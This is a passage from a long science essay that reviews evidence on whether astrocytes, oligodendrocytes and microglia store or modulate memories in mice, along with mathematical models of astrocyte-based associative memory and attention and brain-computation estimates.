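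This is strong evidence that astrocytes modulate a memory. Dewa and colleagues doubt that the astrocytes directly encode it, because interfering with them didn't change the first recall. The blocker couldn't have changed that recall, since the team tagged the cells only at that point, but the extra receptors were in place before training and didn't change it either. They suggest that the astrocytes act as an "eligibility trace", a temporary chemical change that helps a memory stabilise if the experience is repeated within a few days.

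### Fear signals in the amygdala

Bukalo, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Astrocytes enable amygdala neural representations supporting memory*, studied the recall of a sound in male mice. They paired a noise with a shock three times, then played the noise many times without a shock until the mice mostly stopped freezing, a process called extinction.

Calcium in amygdala astrocytes closely followed the mice's fear. It rose in response to the noise when they were afraid, fell during extinction, and rose again when they heard the noise in the original chamber, where their fear returned. A statistical model could also be used to detect from astrocyte activity when the noise was playing. This doesn't show that astrocytes store what the noise means, because they may simply respond to neurons that do.

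The researchers then changed the calcium signals using artificial receptors that respond to a drug. One receptor, which excites neurons, caused a brief surge of calcium in astrocytes and then suppressed it for at least two hours, during which the researchers tested mice. The other receptor normally inhibits neurons, but it increased calcium activity in astrocytes.

| Astrocyte calcium during extinction training | Freezing early in training | Freezing at a test the next day |
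|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | Less than controls | More than controls |
| Increased | More than controls | More than controls |

The first column of results suggests that astrocytes affect how strongly a mouse expresses an existing memory. The second suggests that either change interfered with learning that the noise had become safe (extinction). The hippocampus may work differently. *Astrocytes in Fear Memory Processing* describes a study in which suppressing astrocyte calcium in the hippocampus impaired extinction, but increasing it helped.

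Suppressing astrocyte calcium just before or after the original training made no difference to later fear. It also didn't affect the mice's reaction to shocks or their behaviour in tests of anxiety. Neither the drug nor the artificial receptor had an effect on its own.

Bukalo and colleagues also recorded from amygdala neurons. Suppressing astrocyte calcium didn't change the neurons' total response to the noise, but fewer of them became more active when it played. The researchers estimated that each neuron carried about a third less information about the noise. A general failure of upkeep doesn't easily explain this, because it would probably have changed the total response too. The result supports modulation and suggests that neurons need normal astrocyte signals to represent the noise properly. It doesn't support storage, since the mice formed the memory without normal calcium signals in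 these astrocytes.

### The debate over storage

Marta Navarrete of the Cajal Neuroscience Center makes the strongest claim for astrocytes. She told Brzostowicki that they are "necessary and also sufficient for memory". In 2026, she and her colleagues proposed the term "astroengram". Her group trained mice to associate a flash of light with sugar water from two dispensers, and tagged active astrocytes in the nucleus accumbens, a region that processes rewards. Reactivating these astrocytes strengthened the mice's preference for their favourite dispenser, and silencing them made the mice visit both dispensers more evenly.

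The experiment is useful partly because it doesn't involve fear. Ciaran Murphy-Royal argues that studies of fear may confuse memory with emotion. When his group reduced the receptors for stress signals on astrocytes in the amygdala, mice became fearless and peered over the edge of a raised platform. A fearless mouse might freeze less even if it remembered the shock. Fearlessness can't easily explain a preference for one dispenser, although modulation would still be expected to strengthen or weaken an existing preference.

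Jun Nagai, who led the work by Dewa and colleagues, thinks it is too early to call astrocytes part of the engram. No experiment has shown that they can switch a memory on and off as cleanly as neurons can. Murphy-Royal adds that the astrocytes' heightened response in Nagai's study lasts only about two weeks, whereas a memory can last a lifetime. This is a good objection to the idea that those astrocytes store a memory permanently, but not to the claim that they help to stabilise it in the first few days.

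The tools also leave room for doubt. The artificial receptors were designed for neurons, and Bukalo's results show that they can behave very differently in astrocytes. Nagai's group used a blocker that stays in the cells permanently, so it can't show exactly when the astrocytes' signals matter. Because gap junctions connect astrocytes, activating a tagged group may also affect its neighbours.

Some researchers want to activate tagged astrocytes while silencing the neurons around them, to see whether the astrocytes can trigger recall alone. Murphy-Royal doubts this would work, because the mouse can't freeze without neurons. He is right that a failure would prove little, since astrocytes could store a memory even if they need neurons to express it.

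In a more informative experiment, researchers would train a mouse to form two memories that use the same brain region, then reverse the lasting change in the astrocytes linked to one of them. If the mouse lost only that memory, and the connections between its neurons were unchanged, the astrocytes would probably have stored part of it. If the connections had changed too, the astrocytes might only have been maintaining them.

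Ramirez, whose work helped establish the role of neurons in memory, expects researchers to find that astrocytes play a causal part in it. Experiments so far support a causal role, showing that astrocytes can modulate memories and that some of their signals are necessary for normal recall. None shows that astrocytes store what an animal has learned.

### From animals to people

Parts of the noradrenaline pathway are found in flies, fish and mice, so they probably exist in people too. In fruit fly larvae, chemical relatives of noradrenaline raise calcium in astrocytes, which seem to influence neurons through adenosine. But these experiments tested simple behaviours: giving up, fearing a place or a sound, and choosing a source of sugar water. They show that astrocytes can influence behaviour and memory, but not whether they contribute to inference or planning.

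Researchers also cannot repeat these experiments in people, because the experiments involve genetically modifying brain cells. In 2013, Xiaoning Han, Maiken Nedergaard, Steven Goldman and colleagues instead injected newborn mice with human glial progenitors, which can develop into astrocytes or oligodendrocytes. Many of the cells survived and spread through the forebrain, and some became astrocytes that were larger and more complex than those of mice, as human astrocytes normally are. Calcium signals also travelled faster through them.

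As adults, these mice learned faster than ordinary mice in several tests, including fear conditioning and finding the way out of a maze. Their synapses also strengthened more easily. Mice that received mouse progenitors instead did not improve, so the benefit didn't come simply from the injection or from having extra glia.

This experiment is the best evidence that human glia differ from mouse glia in a way that affects learning. It doesn't isolate the effect of astrocytes, because many of the human cells remained progenitors. The team traced part of the effect to TNF-α, a signalling molecule that makes synapses easier to strengthen, which again suggests that glia modulate learning rather than store memories. The experiment also can't show how much of the difference between human and mouse intelligence is due to glia, because the mice still had mouse neurons and learned faster only at things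 ordinary mice can learn.

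## Models of what astrocytes could compute

Theorists have modeled how astrocytes could store memories, but no experiment has shown that they do. Several of the models build on the Hopfield network, a simple mathematical model of memory that the physicist John Hopfield published in 1982.

### The Hopfield network

A Hopfield network recalls a stored pattern from a damaged copy. Each of its N neurons is either on (+1) or off (−1), and a memory is one pattern of these values across all the neurons. The weight between two neurons is the sum, over all stored patterns, of the product of their values, so it is positive if the two match in most patterns and negative if they differ in most.

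Every state of the network has an energy:

**energy = −½ × Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ**

Here xᵢ is the current value of neuron i, wᵢⱼ is the weight between neurons i and j, and the sum covers all pairs. To recall a memory, the network starts from the damaged pattern and flips a neuron whenever this lowers the energy. When recall succeeds, the network stops at the stored pattern most like the damaged one.

With N neurons, the network can hold only about 0.14N random patterns, or 14 for 100 neurons. If it stores more, memories merge and the network settles into states that match none of them. Krotov and Hopfield (2016) explain why in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, using the network's energy. The energy is −½ times the sum of the patterns' squared overlaps with the current state. A pattern's overlap is the number of neurons that match minus the number that don't.

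Suppose 90 of 100 neurons match the right memory, giving an overlap of 80, and each unrelated memory has an overlap of 10. The right memory contributes 80² = 6,400 to the sum and each unrelated memory contributes 100, so 64 unrelated memories together contribute as much as the right one. If the energy used fourth powers instead of squares, it would take 4,096 unrelated memories to equal the right one's contribution.

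Higher powers also let a network store relationships that can't be expressed through pairs of neurons. Krotov and Hopfield give an example in which a third neuron should be on only if exactly one of the first two is. (An extra granule cell solved much the same problem in the cerebellum.) With squares, all eight possible states have the same energy, so nothing favors the four correct ones, but cubes give those four lower energy than the rest.

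Such a network is hard to build from brain cells. Fourth powers involve products of four neurons' values, so the effect of one neuron on another has to depend on two more, but an ordinary synapse connects only two neurons. Extra neurons can supply the missing interactions, but in the best-known design of this kind, the number of extra neurons has to grow in proportion to the number of memories.

### Storing memories inside an astrocyte

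Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov (2025), in *Neuron–astrocyte associative memory*, propose that an astrocyte could supply them instead. Their model has three kinds of variable:

- xᵢ is the voltage of neuron i, and φᵢ is its firing rate.
- sᵢⱼ is the state of the synapse between neurons i and j, and gᵢⱼ is its strength.
- pᵢⱼ is the calcium level in the astrocyte process (a fine branch) that wraps this synapse, and ψᵢⱼ is the signal it produces.

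Each variable changes at its own speed, which depends on a time constant τ:

**τₙ × rate of change of xᵢ = −λxᵢ + Σ gᵢⱼφⱼ**

**τₛ × rate of change of sᵢⱼ = −αsᵢⱼ + φᵢφⱼ + ψᵢⱼ**

**τₚ × rate of change of pᵢⱼ = −γpᵢⱼ + Σ Tᵢⱼₖₗψₖₗ + gᵢⱼ**

The first term in each equation makes the variable decay. The rest of the first equation describes an ordinary network, in which each neuron adds up its weighted inputs. In the second, a synapse strengthens when both its neurons fire, and it also responds to the astrocyte. In the third, calcium in an astrocyte process depends on the process's own synapse and on calcium elsewhere in the cell. The coupling Tᵢⱼₖₗ is how strongly the process at synapse kl affects the one at synapse ij.

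To see what the astrocyte adds, ignore decay in the last two equations and find where the synapses and calcium stop changing. The second equation then gives ψᵢⱼ = −φᵢφⱼ, and putting this into the third gives

**gᵢⱼ = Σ Tᵢⱼₖₗφₖφₗ**

The strength of the synapse between neurons i and j now depends on whether neurons k and l, which may be far away, are firing together. Neuron i's input becomes a sum of products of three firing rates, as an energy function with fourth powers requires.

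The model stores a set of patterns by setting the strength of each coupling, T. It multiplies the values of the four neurons in each pattern, then adds the products to get T. The memories are therefore stored in how readily calcium or another messenger passes between parts of the astrocyte. Kozachkov and colleagues calculate that the number of memories can grow as N³, where N is the number of neurons. The model also has N² synapses and N² processes, so the number of memories per component can grow in proportion to N.

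### What the extra capacity costs

Krotov and Hopfield's formula allows a comparison at the same error rate. It gives 0.14N patterns for the Hopfield network and (0.14 ÷ 15) × N³, or about 0.0093N³, with fourth powers:

| Neurons | Patterns, Hopfield | Weights, Hopfield | Patterns, astrocyte model | Couplings, astrocyte model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 10,000 | 9,300 | 100 million |
| 1,000 | 140 | 1 million | 9.3 million | 1 trillion |

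These figures allow each neuron a 0.5% chance of error. For perfect recall with 100 neurons, the limits are about 11 and 7,200.

The astrocyte model stores far more than the Hopfield network, but it also has far more adjustable connections. Many of the weights and couplings are equal because the order of the neurons in a product doesn't matter. If we count each distinct value once, both models store between 0.2 and 0.3 bits per value, so the astrocyte adds capacity by adding connections.

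A real astrocyte probably doesn't have that many couplings. A human astrocyte covers between 270,000 and 2 million synapses, according to figures cited in an earlier paper by Kozachkov and two other colleagues. In the model, where every neuron connects to every other, about 500 to 1,400 neurons would form that many synapses. A single astrocyte would then need about a trillion couplings, while the whole brain has only 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses.

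Kozachkov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether processes can communicate in such detail. They estimate that storing K memories in a network of N neurons takes at least K ÷ N couplings per process. If each process affected only ten neighbours, a network of 1,000 neurons could store at most about 10,000 patterns. By the same rule, a Hopfield network of that size could store at most 1,000, so astrocytes would still increase capacity, but by much less.

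The published simulations don't test the claimed capacity. In the first, the network stored 25 small images and correctly retrieved the four that the researchers report. Each image was a pattern of 768 binary values, according to an earlier version of the paper, Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov's *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory* (2023). A Hopfield network of that size could store about 107 random patterns, though images resemble one another and are harder to distinguish.

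In the second simulation, the network learned to fill in images with about 40% of their pixels missing. This version didn't require the connection from neuron i to neuron j to equal the one from j to i, a condition real synapses don't meet. But it gave all the processes that respond to the same input neuron a single calcium level, which removed most of the couplings. Training adjusted ordinary synaptic weights too, so the result doesn't show that the astrocyte held the memories.

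### Astrocytes and attention

Astrocytes might also perform a calculation that transformers use. Transformers are the artificial networks behind most large language models, and their central operation is called attention. For each word, or token, the network computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. Its output for the current word is a weighted average of all the words' values, where the weight of word i is

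**weight of word i = e^(match between key i and the query) ÷ Σ e^(match between key j and the query)**

This formula is called a softmax. If three words have matches of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 67%, 24% and 9%.

The denominator is awkward for a brain circuit because it combines words that arrived at different times and has to scale many synapses at once. In *Building transformers from neurons and astrocytes*, Kozachkov, Kastanenka and Krotov (2023) suggest that an astrocyte could calculate it:

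1. As each word arrives, synapses between two layers of neurons change to record its key and value. The connections from the first layer to the astrocyte also change, and keep a running total of the keys.
2. The query then activates the first layer. Calcium rises in each astrocyte process according to this activity and the running total, and evens out across the cell.
3. The resulting calcium level approximates the denominator, and the astrocyte divides the strength of every synapse by it.

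The approximation requires many neurons with suitable responses in the first layer. To test the approximation, the researchers copied weights from a small language model called ALBERT into the circuit and gave it 200 words. With 100,000 neurons in that layer, the simulated calcium closely followed ALBERT's denominators. This confirms the mathematics, but the circuit didn't have to learn its weights.

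The paper also describes a circuit that performs the same computation without an astrocyte, using an inhibitory neuron that divides the other neurons' inputs. Kozachkov and colleagues prefer the astrocyte version, partly because neuroscientists dispute whether inhibition can divide signals in this way. But even if the brain does compute something like attention, astrocytes may not be responsible.

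The memory and attention models require calcium to spread in opposite ways. The 2025 model approximates attention if the couplings between astrocyte processes are all equal, so that calcium spreads evenly, but to store many memories it needs couplings that differ from pair to pair.

### Letting memories compete

Vivet and Arenas (2026), in *Emergent Self-Attention from Astrocyte-Gated Associative Memory Dynamics*, get a softmax in another way. They give each memory in a Hopfield network its own astrocyte "gain", which multiplies that memory's contribution to the weights. The gains add up to 1. A memory's gain grows if it matches the network's current state better than the others do, which pulls the state closer to that memory and increases the gain further. A second term stops one memory from taking everything. When the gains settle, they equal

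**gain of memory m = e^(fₘ ÷ T) ÷ Σ e^(f ÷ T)**

where fₘ is the squared overlap with memory m divided by 2N, and T sets how evenly the gains are spread. (This T is unrelated to the couplings.)

In simulations with 20 neurons and 2 to 200 random patterns, this model made fewer errors on average than both the Hopfield network and the 2025 astrocyte model, and its advantage was largest with many patterns. But Krotov and Hopfield's formula gives a capacity of only about 75 patterns at this size for the 2025 model, so much of the test exceeded that model's expected capacity.

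The model works badly when neurons are much faster than astrocytes, as they are in the brain. The neurons can settle on a wrong memory before the gains have changed, and the astrocyte then strengthens the mistake. In another test, Vivet and Arenas attribute the errors that occur with slow astrocytes to stopping the simulation too early. However, only the ratio of the two speeds affects where the model ends up, so a longer run wouldn't necessarily help.

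The gains also have no obvious physical counterpart. In a Hopfield network, each synapse's weight combines contributions from every memory. An astrocyte that strengthened the synapse would strengthen all of these contributions, but in the model it must strengthen only one. Vivet and Arenas describe the gain as a summary of several biological processes, and say that researchers have yet to identify which of them could produce this competition.

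### Astrocyte-inspired machine learning

Engineers have borrowed some of these ideas. In *RMAAT*, Mia, Bal and Sengupta (2026) built a transformer that compresses its memory of earlier text on a schedule taken from simulated astrocytes. They report competitive accuracy and lower memory use on Long Range Arena, a set of tests with long inputs.

In *Astrocyte Biocomputing*, O'Neill, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) describe an algorithm that uses slow, astrocyte-like rhythms to detect when incoming data has changed. Adding it improved anomaly detection in three datasets. On one, the score rose from 0.32 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect. On another, it rose from 0.68 to 0.83, still below the previous best of 0.96.

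They also report that astrocyte-like units can speed up a method for training networks without backpropagation, the standard approach, which many neuroscientists doubt the brain uses. But in their image-recognition test, they used backpropagation to work out what the astrocyte-like units should do. None of these results is evidence about real astrocytes, because an algorithm can be useful whether or not the brain uses it.

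### How well the models fit real astrocytes

In MIT's *Overlooked cells might explain the human brain’s huge storage capacity*, Slotine argues that evolution had no particular reason not to use astrocytes for computation, since each one contacts hundreds of thousands of synapses. That makes the idea worth testing, but experiments support the models' assumptions very unevenly:

| Assumption | Which model needs it | Evidence |
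|---|---|---|
| Calcium in astrocytes responds to nearby synapses | All | Strong |
| Astrocytes naturally adjust synapses | All | Good for some signals, disputed for others |
| Calcium divides the strength of many synapses by a shared amount | Attention (2023) | Indirect |
| Learning changes the couplings between particular processes | Memory (2025) | None so far |
| Each memory has its own gain | Competing memories (2026) | None so far |

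To support the third assumption, Kozachkov and colleagues cite a study in which astrocytes in the hypothalamus scaled the strength of the synapses they wrapped by a common factor. They also cite evidence that astrocytes weaken synapses when neurons are very active and strengthen them when neurons are quiet. That adjustment usually takes hours or days, but the model requires a new adjustment for every word.

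Speed is a problem for the attention model. The fastest astrocyte responses take a few hundred milliseconds, which might be just quick enough for speech at two or three words per second. But the calcium has to even out across the cell. Calcium waves travel at a few tens of micrometres per second, so they would take about a second or more to cross an astrocyte. The connections from neurons to the astrocyte must also change with each word, and Kozachkov and colleagues say nobody has yet observed such changes in under a second.

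The memory model can tolerate slower signals, because its stable states don't depend on how fast each part responds. It could perhaps explain a memory that takes a few seconds to come back, but it is unlikely to explain how people recognise a face in a fraction of a second. The model also needs calcium to stay local enough for each synapse to have its own signal. Astrocytes produce very local calcium signals, but their leaflets mostly wrap synapses in clusters, so neighbouring synapses may often share a signal.

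Kozachkov and colleagues predict that stopping calcium from spreading inside astrocytes would seriously impair recall. Intact recall would be good evidence against the model, but impaired recall wouldn't confirm it, because astrocytes might instead support or modulate memories that neurons store. Some evidence against the model already comes from the amygdala, where suppressing astrocyte calcium around the time of training didn't stop mice from forming a fear memory. But the suppression may have been incomplete, and the model allows for messengers other than calcium.

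A more direct test would be to activate one synapse at a time and record calcium in many processes of the same astrocyte, before and after an animal learns something. Under the memory model, learning should change the couplings between particular processes, including some that are far apart. If the effect of one process on another depended only on distance and stayed the same after learning, the couplings could not be storing the memory.

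## Myelin-forming cells and microglia in learning

Oligodendrocytes wrap axons in myelin, which insulates them and affects when signals arrive. Adult brains keep adding myelin. Microglia, the brain's immune cells, can change a circuit by removing synapses or helping neurons form them.

### How myelin changes a signal's arrival time

In a bare axon, a spike advances slowly because it must open channels in one patch of membrane after another. Myelin reduces both the charge that leaks through the membrane and the charge needed to change its voltage, so the voltage change spreads rapidly along a wrapped stretch. Channels clustered in the short gaps between sheaths, called nodes of Ranvier, renew the spike.

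The delay is the length of the axon divided by the speed of the spike. Here are some round numbers for an axon 10 centimetres long, enough to connect distant parts of the human cortex:

| Axon | Speed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | 0.5 metres per second | 200 ms |
| Myelinated | 5 metres per second | 20 ms |
| Myelinated, 10% faster | 5.5 metres per second | 18.2 ms |

A 10% increase in speed makes the signal arrive 1.8 milliseconds earlier. Adding myelin to one bare millimetre of an otherwise myelinated axon would save as much time, because the spike would cross that millimetre in 0.2 milliseconds instead of 2.

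Such small shifts can matter because many synapses strengthen when an incoming spike arrives just before the receiving neuron fires, and weaken when it arrives just after. Suppose a spike usually arrives 1 millisecond after the neuron fires. If it came 1.8 milliseconds earlier, it would arrive 0.8 milliseconds before the neuron fired, and repeating this could strengthen the synapse instead of weakening it. A neuron is also more likely to fire when several inputs arrive together. Faster isn't always better, because speeding up one input could just as easily separate it from the others as align it with them.

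### Blocking new myelin in adult mice

According to the review *Life-long oligodendrocyte development and plasticity*, researchers call changes in myelin that respond to neural activity "adaptive myelination" because they presume these changes benefit the animal. To test whether learning needs new myelin, several groups have deleted the gene *Myrf* from oligodendrocyte precursors in adult mice. Without it, the precursors can't mature into myelin-forming cells, but existing oligodendrocytes and their sheaths survive.

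In 2014, Ian McKenzie, William Richardson and colleagues used this method to cut production of new oligodendrocytes to about 10% of normal. Three weeks later, they gave the mice a running wheel with unevenly spaced rungs. The treated mice spent as much time running as controls and improved with practice, but remained slower. A third of the 36 controls ran farther in a week than the best of the 32 treated mice. Mice that had learned to use the wheel before the deletion ran as well as controls afterwards, so the deletion hadn't simply made the mice clumsy.

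Pan, Mayoral and colleagues (2020), in *Preservation of a remote fear memory requires new myelin formation*, tested memory by giving mice shocks in a chamber and later measuring how long they froze there. Steadman, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Disruption of Oligodendrogenesis Impairs Memory Consolidation in Adult Mice*, used a water maze. They trained mice to find a platform in a pool, then removed it and measured how long the mice searched where it had been.

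| Experiment | Task | When the deletion began | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | Uneven wheel | Before training | Slower running |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Uneven wheel | After training | None |
| Pan and colleagues | Fear of a chamber | Before training | Normal after 1 day; 24 percentage points less freezing after 30 days |
| Steadman and colleagues | Water maze | During training | Less accurate search after 1 day |
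| Steadman and colleagues | Water maze | Just after training | Normal after 1 day; less accurate search after 28 days |
| Steadman and colleagues | Water maze | 25 days after training | None |

The last two rows suggest that new oligodendrocytes help a memory to last but aren't needed to recall it. *Rescue of Long-Term Spatial Memory by 7,8-Dihydroxyflavone in Mice with Reduced Oligodendrogenesis* (Rawlings-Mortimer and Johansen-Berg, 2023), from a separate group, also reports poor water-maze memory after 28 days. A drug given after each training session restored the memory and increased the number of new oligodendrocytes, but it also acts on neurons, so the new cells may not explain the recovery.

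To test the opposite change, Pan and colleagues gave mice clemastine, a drug that promotes myelin formation. These mice stayed afraid of the chamber for a month, while mice given dummy injections became less afraid. The drug had no such effect in mice that couldn't make new oligodendrocytes. However, it also made normal mice more afraid of a similar chamber, so their memory may have lasted longer but been less precise.

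*Oligodendrocyte dynamics dictate cognitive performance outcomes of working memory training in mice* used the task closest to reasoning, mazes that require a mouse to keep track of where it has been. Blocking new oligodendrocytes greatly reduced the benefit of training. Among normal mice, those that produced more new oligodendrocytes during training performed better.

### Is it really about timing?

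Steadman and colleagues looked for an effect on timing by recording brain activity during sleep. They compared ripples (brief bursts of activity in the hippocampus) with spindles (slower bursts in the prefrontal cortex). Coordination between the two helps stabilise memories. After fear training, this coordination increased in normal mice but not in mice with the deletion, which also froze less four weeks later.

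This fits the idea that myelin helps signals from different regions arrive at the right time. But the researchers made the recordings immediately after training, and new myelin takes much longer to form. Pan and colleagues labelled and tracked precursors and found almost no new myelinating cells after 7 days, some after 14 and more after 30. Sheaths formed in response to the training therefore came too late to explain the difference in coordination.

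The wheel experiments have a similar problem. In 2016, Richardson's group reported that the deletion affected running within two to three hours of a mouse first encountering the wheel. Pan and colleagues suggest that immature oligodendrocytes may help neurons before they form myelin, for example by supplying fuel or clustering channels along the axon. Or the mice may have lacked myelin that would normally have formed during the three weeks before training. The experiments are good evidence that some learning depends on new oligodendrocytes, but weaker evidence that it depends on adjusting when spikes arrive.

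### A task in which fewer new cells helped

In *Forelimb Motor Learning and Memory Consolidation Drives Distinct Oligodendrocyte Plasticity*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained mice to reach for food pellets with one paw. In the part of the motor cortex that controls that paw, mice that learned the task made fewer new oligodendrocytes than mice that failed to learn it. The mice that learned also had longer nodes of Ranvier there, which can change the speed of a spike without any new cells.

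The researchers then deleted *Myrf* before training. These mice learned the task better than controls, the opposite of what happened with the uneven wheel. When the researchers deleted the gene after training, the mice did worse on a later test.

The improvement in learning needs replication. It came from 11 treated mice and 12 controls, and the difference in average success rates was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The deletion also lengthened the nodes of mice that had no training, so the benefit may have come from this change in existing axons rather than from the lack of new cells. Still, in earlier imaging of the same task, another group also found that oligodendrocyte production fell during learning and rose over the following two weeks. Whether learning requires more myelin probably depends on the task and the stage of learning, and new cells may be more useful for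 keeping a skill than for acquiring it.

### Scans of people in training

In people, researchers scan white matter before and after training, because they can't delete genes from human oligodendrocytes. The usual method, diffusion MRI, measures the movement of water, which travels more easily along a bundle of axons than across it. In 2009, Jan Scholz, Heidi Johansen-Berg and colleagues found that six weeks of juggling practice changed how water moved in white matter beneath the parietal cortex, an area involved in reaching and in tracking objects. People who didn't practise showed no such change. Other studies have reported changes after people practised working-memory tasks or learned a second language.

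According to *Oligodendroglia are emerging players in several forms of learning and memory*, such findings were controversial at first, but researchers have now established that learning a motor skill changes brain structure. It is harder to show that the change is in myelin, because diffusion also depends on the thickness and packing of axons and on the shape of other cells. Some newer scans are more sensitive to myelin, but *Myelin plasticity and behaviour* points out that other white-matter cells and grey matter change at the same time, so it is still difficult to say which change improved a person's performance.

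People may also rely less on new oligodendrocytes than mice do. In eight-month-old mice, nearly 30% of the oligodendrocytes in the corpus callosum formed after the age of eight weeks. In 2014, Maggie Yeung, Jonas Frisén and colleagues dated human oligodendrocytes using radioactive carbon from nuclear bomb tests and estimated that adults replace only about 1 in 300 of those in the corpus callosum each year. The human brain could still adapt its myelin if existing oligodendrocytes reshape their sheaths, but the *Myrf* experiments don't test that.

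### Precursors that receive synapses

Oligodendrocyte precursors are unusual among glia because neurons' axons form synapses on them. The axons release glutamate or GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, onto receptors on the precursor. Tan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From synapse to sheath*, report that these synapses can strengthen after intense activity, much like synapses between neurons, and that young precursors can produce small spikes. These spikes probably amplify signals within the cell and are unlikely to carry information over long distances.

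The best-supported explanation is that these signals help determine whether precursors divide, mature into oligodendrocytes or stay as they are. Deleting most of the precursors' AMPA receptors, which respond to glutamate, hardly affected how often the cells divided but markedly reduced the number of mature oligodendrocytes. Removing part of a GABA receptor from precursors in young mice left certain inhibitory neurons with too little myelin.

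These experiments remove receptors, but glutamate can also reach those receptors by leaking from nearby synapses between neurons. Imaging in living animals also suggests that most contacts between neurons and precursors are short-lived. Tan and colleagues conclude that synapses between neurons and precursors may not be essential for myelination. A decisive experiment would have to remove these synapses without changing the surrounding glutamate.

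Tan and colleagues also describe the synapse as a "computational element" because it can combine patterns of activity over time. That is reasonable for a cell that can either mature or remain a precursor. But a precursor has no axon to pass a result on to neurons, and its known effects on a circuit mostly come later, through the myelin it forms. One exception is that precursors can take in pieces of synapses, as Yohan Auguste, Lucas Cheadle and colleagues showed in the visual system of mice in 2022. Researchers more often associate this function with microglia.

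### How microglia remove synapses

Young brains form more synapses than they keep. The standard account of how microglia help to remove the excess involves the complement system, a set of proteins that also marks bacteria for destruction:

1. A protein called C1q attaches to a synapse.
2. This leads to the attachment of a second protein, C3.
3. A receptor on a microglial cell recognises fragments of C3, and the cell engulfs part of the synapse.

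In 2012, Dorothy Schafer, Beth Stevens and colleagues tested whether microglia remove synapses in newborn mice, in the part of the thalamus that receives signals from the eyes. They found pieces of the eyes' axons inside microglia. When they silenced one eye with a drug, microglia took in more material from that eye's axons, so removal seemed to depend on activity. In mice without the immune protein C3 or its receptor, microglia removed less, and the mice had too many synapses as adults.

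In 2011, Rosa Paolicelli, Cornelius Gross and colleagues reported that microglia in the hippocampus contained synaptic proteins. Young mice without the receptor for fractalkine, a signal from neurons to microglia, temporarily had fewer microglia and too many dendritic spines, where many synapses form.

A cell with part of a synapse inside it may have destroyed a working synapse, or it may have cleared away something that was already breaking down. In 2018, Laetitia Weinhard, Gross and colleagues filmed microglia in slices of mouse hippocampus. They saw the cells nibble at the ends of axons but never engulf a whole spine.

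Mice born without microglia challenge the standard account more strongly. In 2025, Mary O'Keeffe, Peter Kind and colleagues reported that synapses and neurons in the cortex and thalamus of these mice develop largely normally. Microglia may still remove synapses when microglia are present, but other cells or the neurons themselves must be able to remove enough synapses without them. Astrocytes, for example, can also engulf synapses.

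### Learning without microglia

Christopher Parkhurst, Wen-Biao Gan and colleagues published the best-known depletion experiment in 2013. They made mouse microglia sensitive to diphtheria toxin and used the toxin to kill most of them. The mice then improved less at balancing on a rotating rod and did worse in tests of fear memory and of recognising new objects. Training also led to fewer new synapses, which was surprising because microglia are known for removing synapses. Deleting the gene for BDNF, a protein that helps synapses grow, from microglia alone caused many of the same problems.

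Other methods give different results. In 2014, Monica Elmore, Kim Green and colleagues used a drug to eliminate nearly all microglia from adult mice and found no deficits in learning or memory. In 2020, Yan Gu's group found that depleting microglia after fear training made mice forget less. *Noteworthy perspectives on microglia in neuropsychiatric disorders* describes the proposed mechanism, in which microglia use C1q to remove spines from the neurons that hold the memory. The same review describes how microglia can also help memories last. Neurons in the hippocampus release a signal called IL-33, which prompts microglia to clear some of the material surrounding synapses. Without IL-33, synapses change less easily and old fear memories are weaker.

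Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Killing microglia with a toxin can provoke inflammation, and the drugs that deplete them can also harm oligodendrocyte precursors. Timing also matters, because removing microglia before learning could prevent useful changes, while removing them afterwards could protect changes that have already happened.

Studying mice that never had microglia avoids the effects of the toxins and drugs used to remove these cells, though the mice's brains may have compensated for the absence. *Microglia regulate central nervous system myelin growth and integrity* reports that such mice learned largely normally and made the usual number of new oligodendrocytes. But six weeks after training, they didn't have the extra myelinated axons found in trained mice with microglia. Mice with more myelinated axons didn't adapt better when the task changed, which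 is a reason not to treat the amount of myelin as a measure of learning.

### Changes over days and computation in the moment

Myelin-forming cells and microglia shape the circuits that then do the computing. A myelin sheath affects every spike that passes through it, including spikes that serve reasoning, but the conduction delay stays nearly the same from one second to the next, whatever the person is thinking about. Someone who solves a puzzle in ten minutes uses the myelin she already has, because a new sheath would take a week or more to form. Most of the evidence on removing synapses also concerns changes over hours or days.

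Both cell types can also act faster. In slices of rat hippocampus, electrically exciting an oligodendrocyte can slightly speed up spikes in the axons it wraps, but there is little evidence that animals use this effect to learn or decide. The evidence for a fast effect of microglia is better. In 2020, Ana Badimon, Anne Schaefer and colleagues found that microglia respond to ATP released around active neurons and help convert it to adenosine, which quiets the neurons. Mice without microglia were more prone to seizures. This feedback affects neurons while they are working, but it responds to how active they are rather than to what their activity represents, so its role is closer to limiting activity than to carrying out a step of reasoning.

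## How estimates of the brain's computing power change when its parts are counted separately

Nobody can measure the computing power of a whole brain, so the well-known estimates are scaled up from something smaller that researchers have measured or modelled, such as a retina, a patch of cerebellum or an average synapse. This works only if the rest of the brain resembles the starting point, but the brain's parts differ a great deal.

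### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started from the retina because neuroscientists understood it well and engineers had written robot vision programs that did similar work. He reasoned as follows:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the eye, and each reports edges or movement in its own patch of the image.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.
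3. The retina seems to process about ten images per second, so matching it takes 10⁶ × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The fourth step, scaling by volume, matters most. In the 1980s, Moravec scaled by the number of neurons instead and got 10¹³. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he explains that he switched to volume because the brain's neurons tend to be much larger than the retina's. The same reasoning applies within the brain, since the cerebellum's granule cells are tiny too. Scaling by neurons gives the cerebellum 80% of the brain's computing power, while scaling by size gives it about 10%. But scaling by size also assigns about 4 × 10¹³ instructions per second to the white matter beneath the cortex, which makes up 40% of the brain's mass and is mostly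 wiring.

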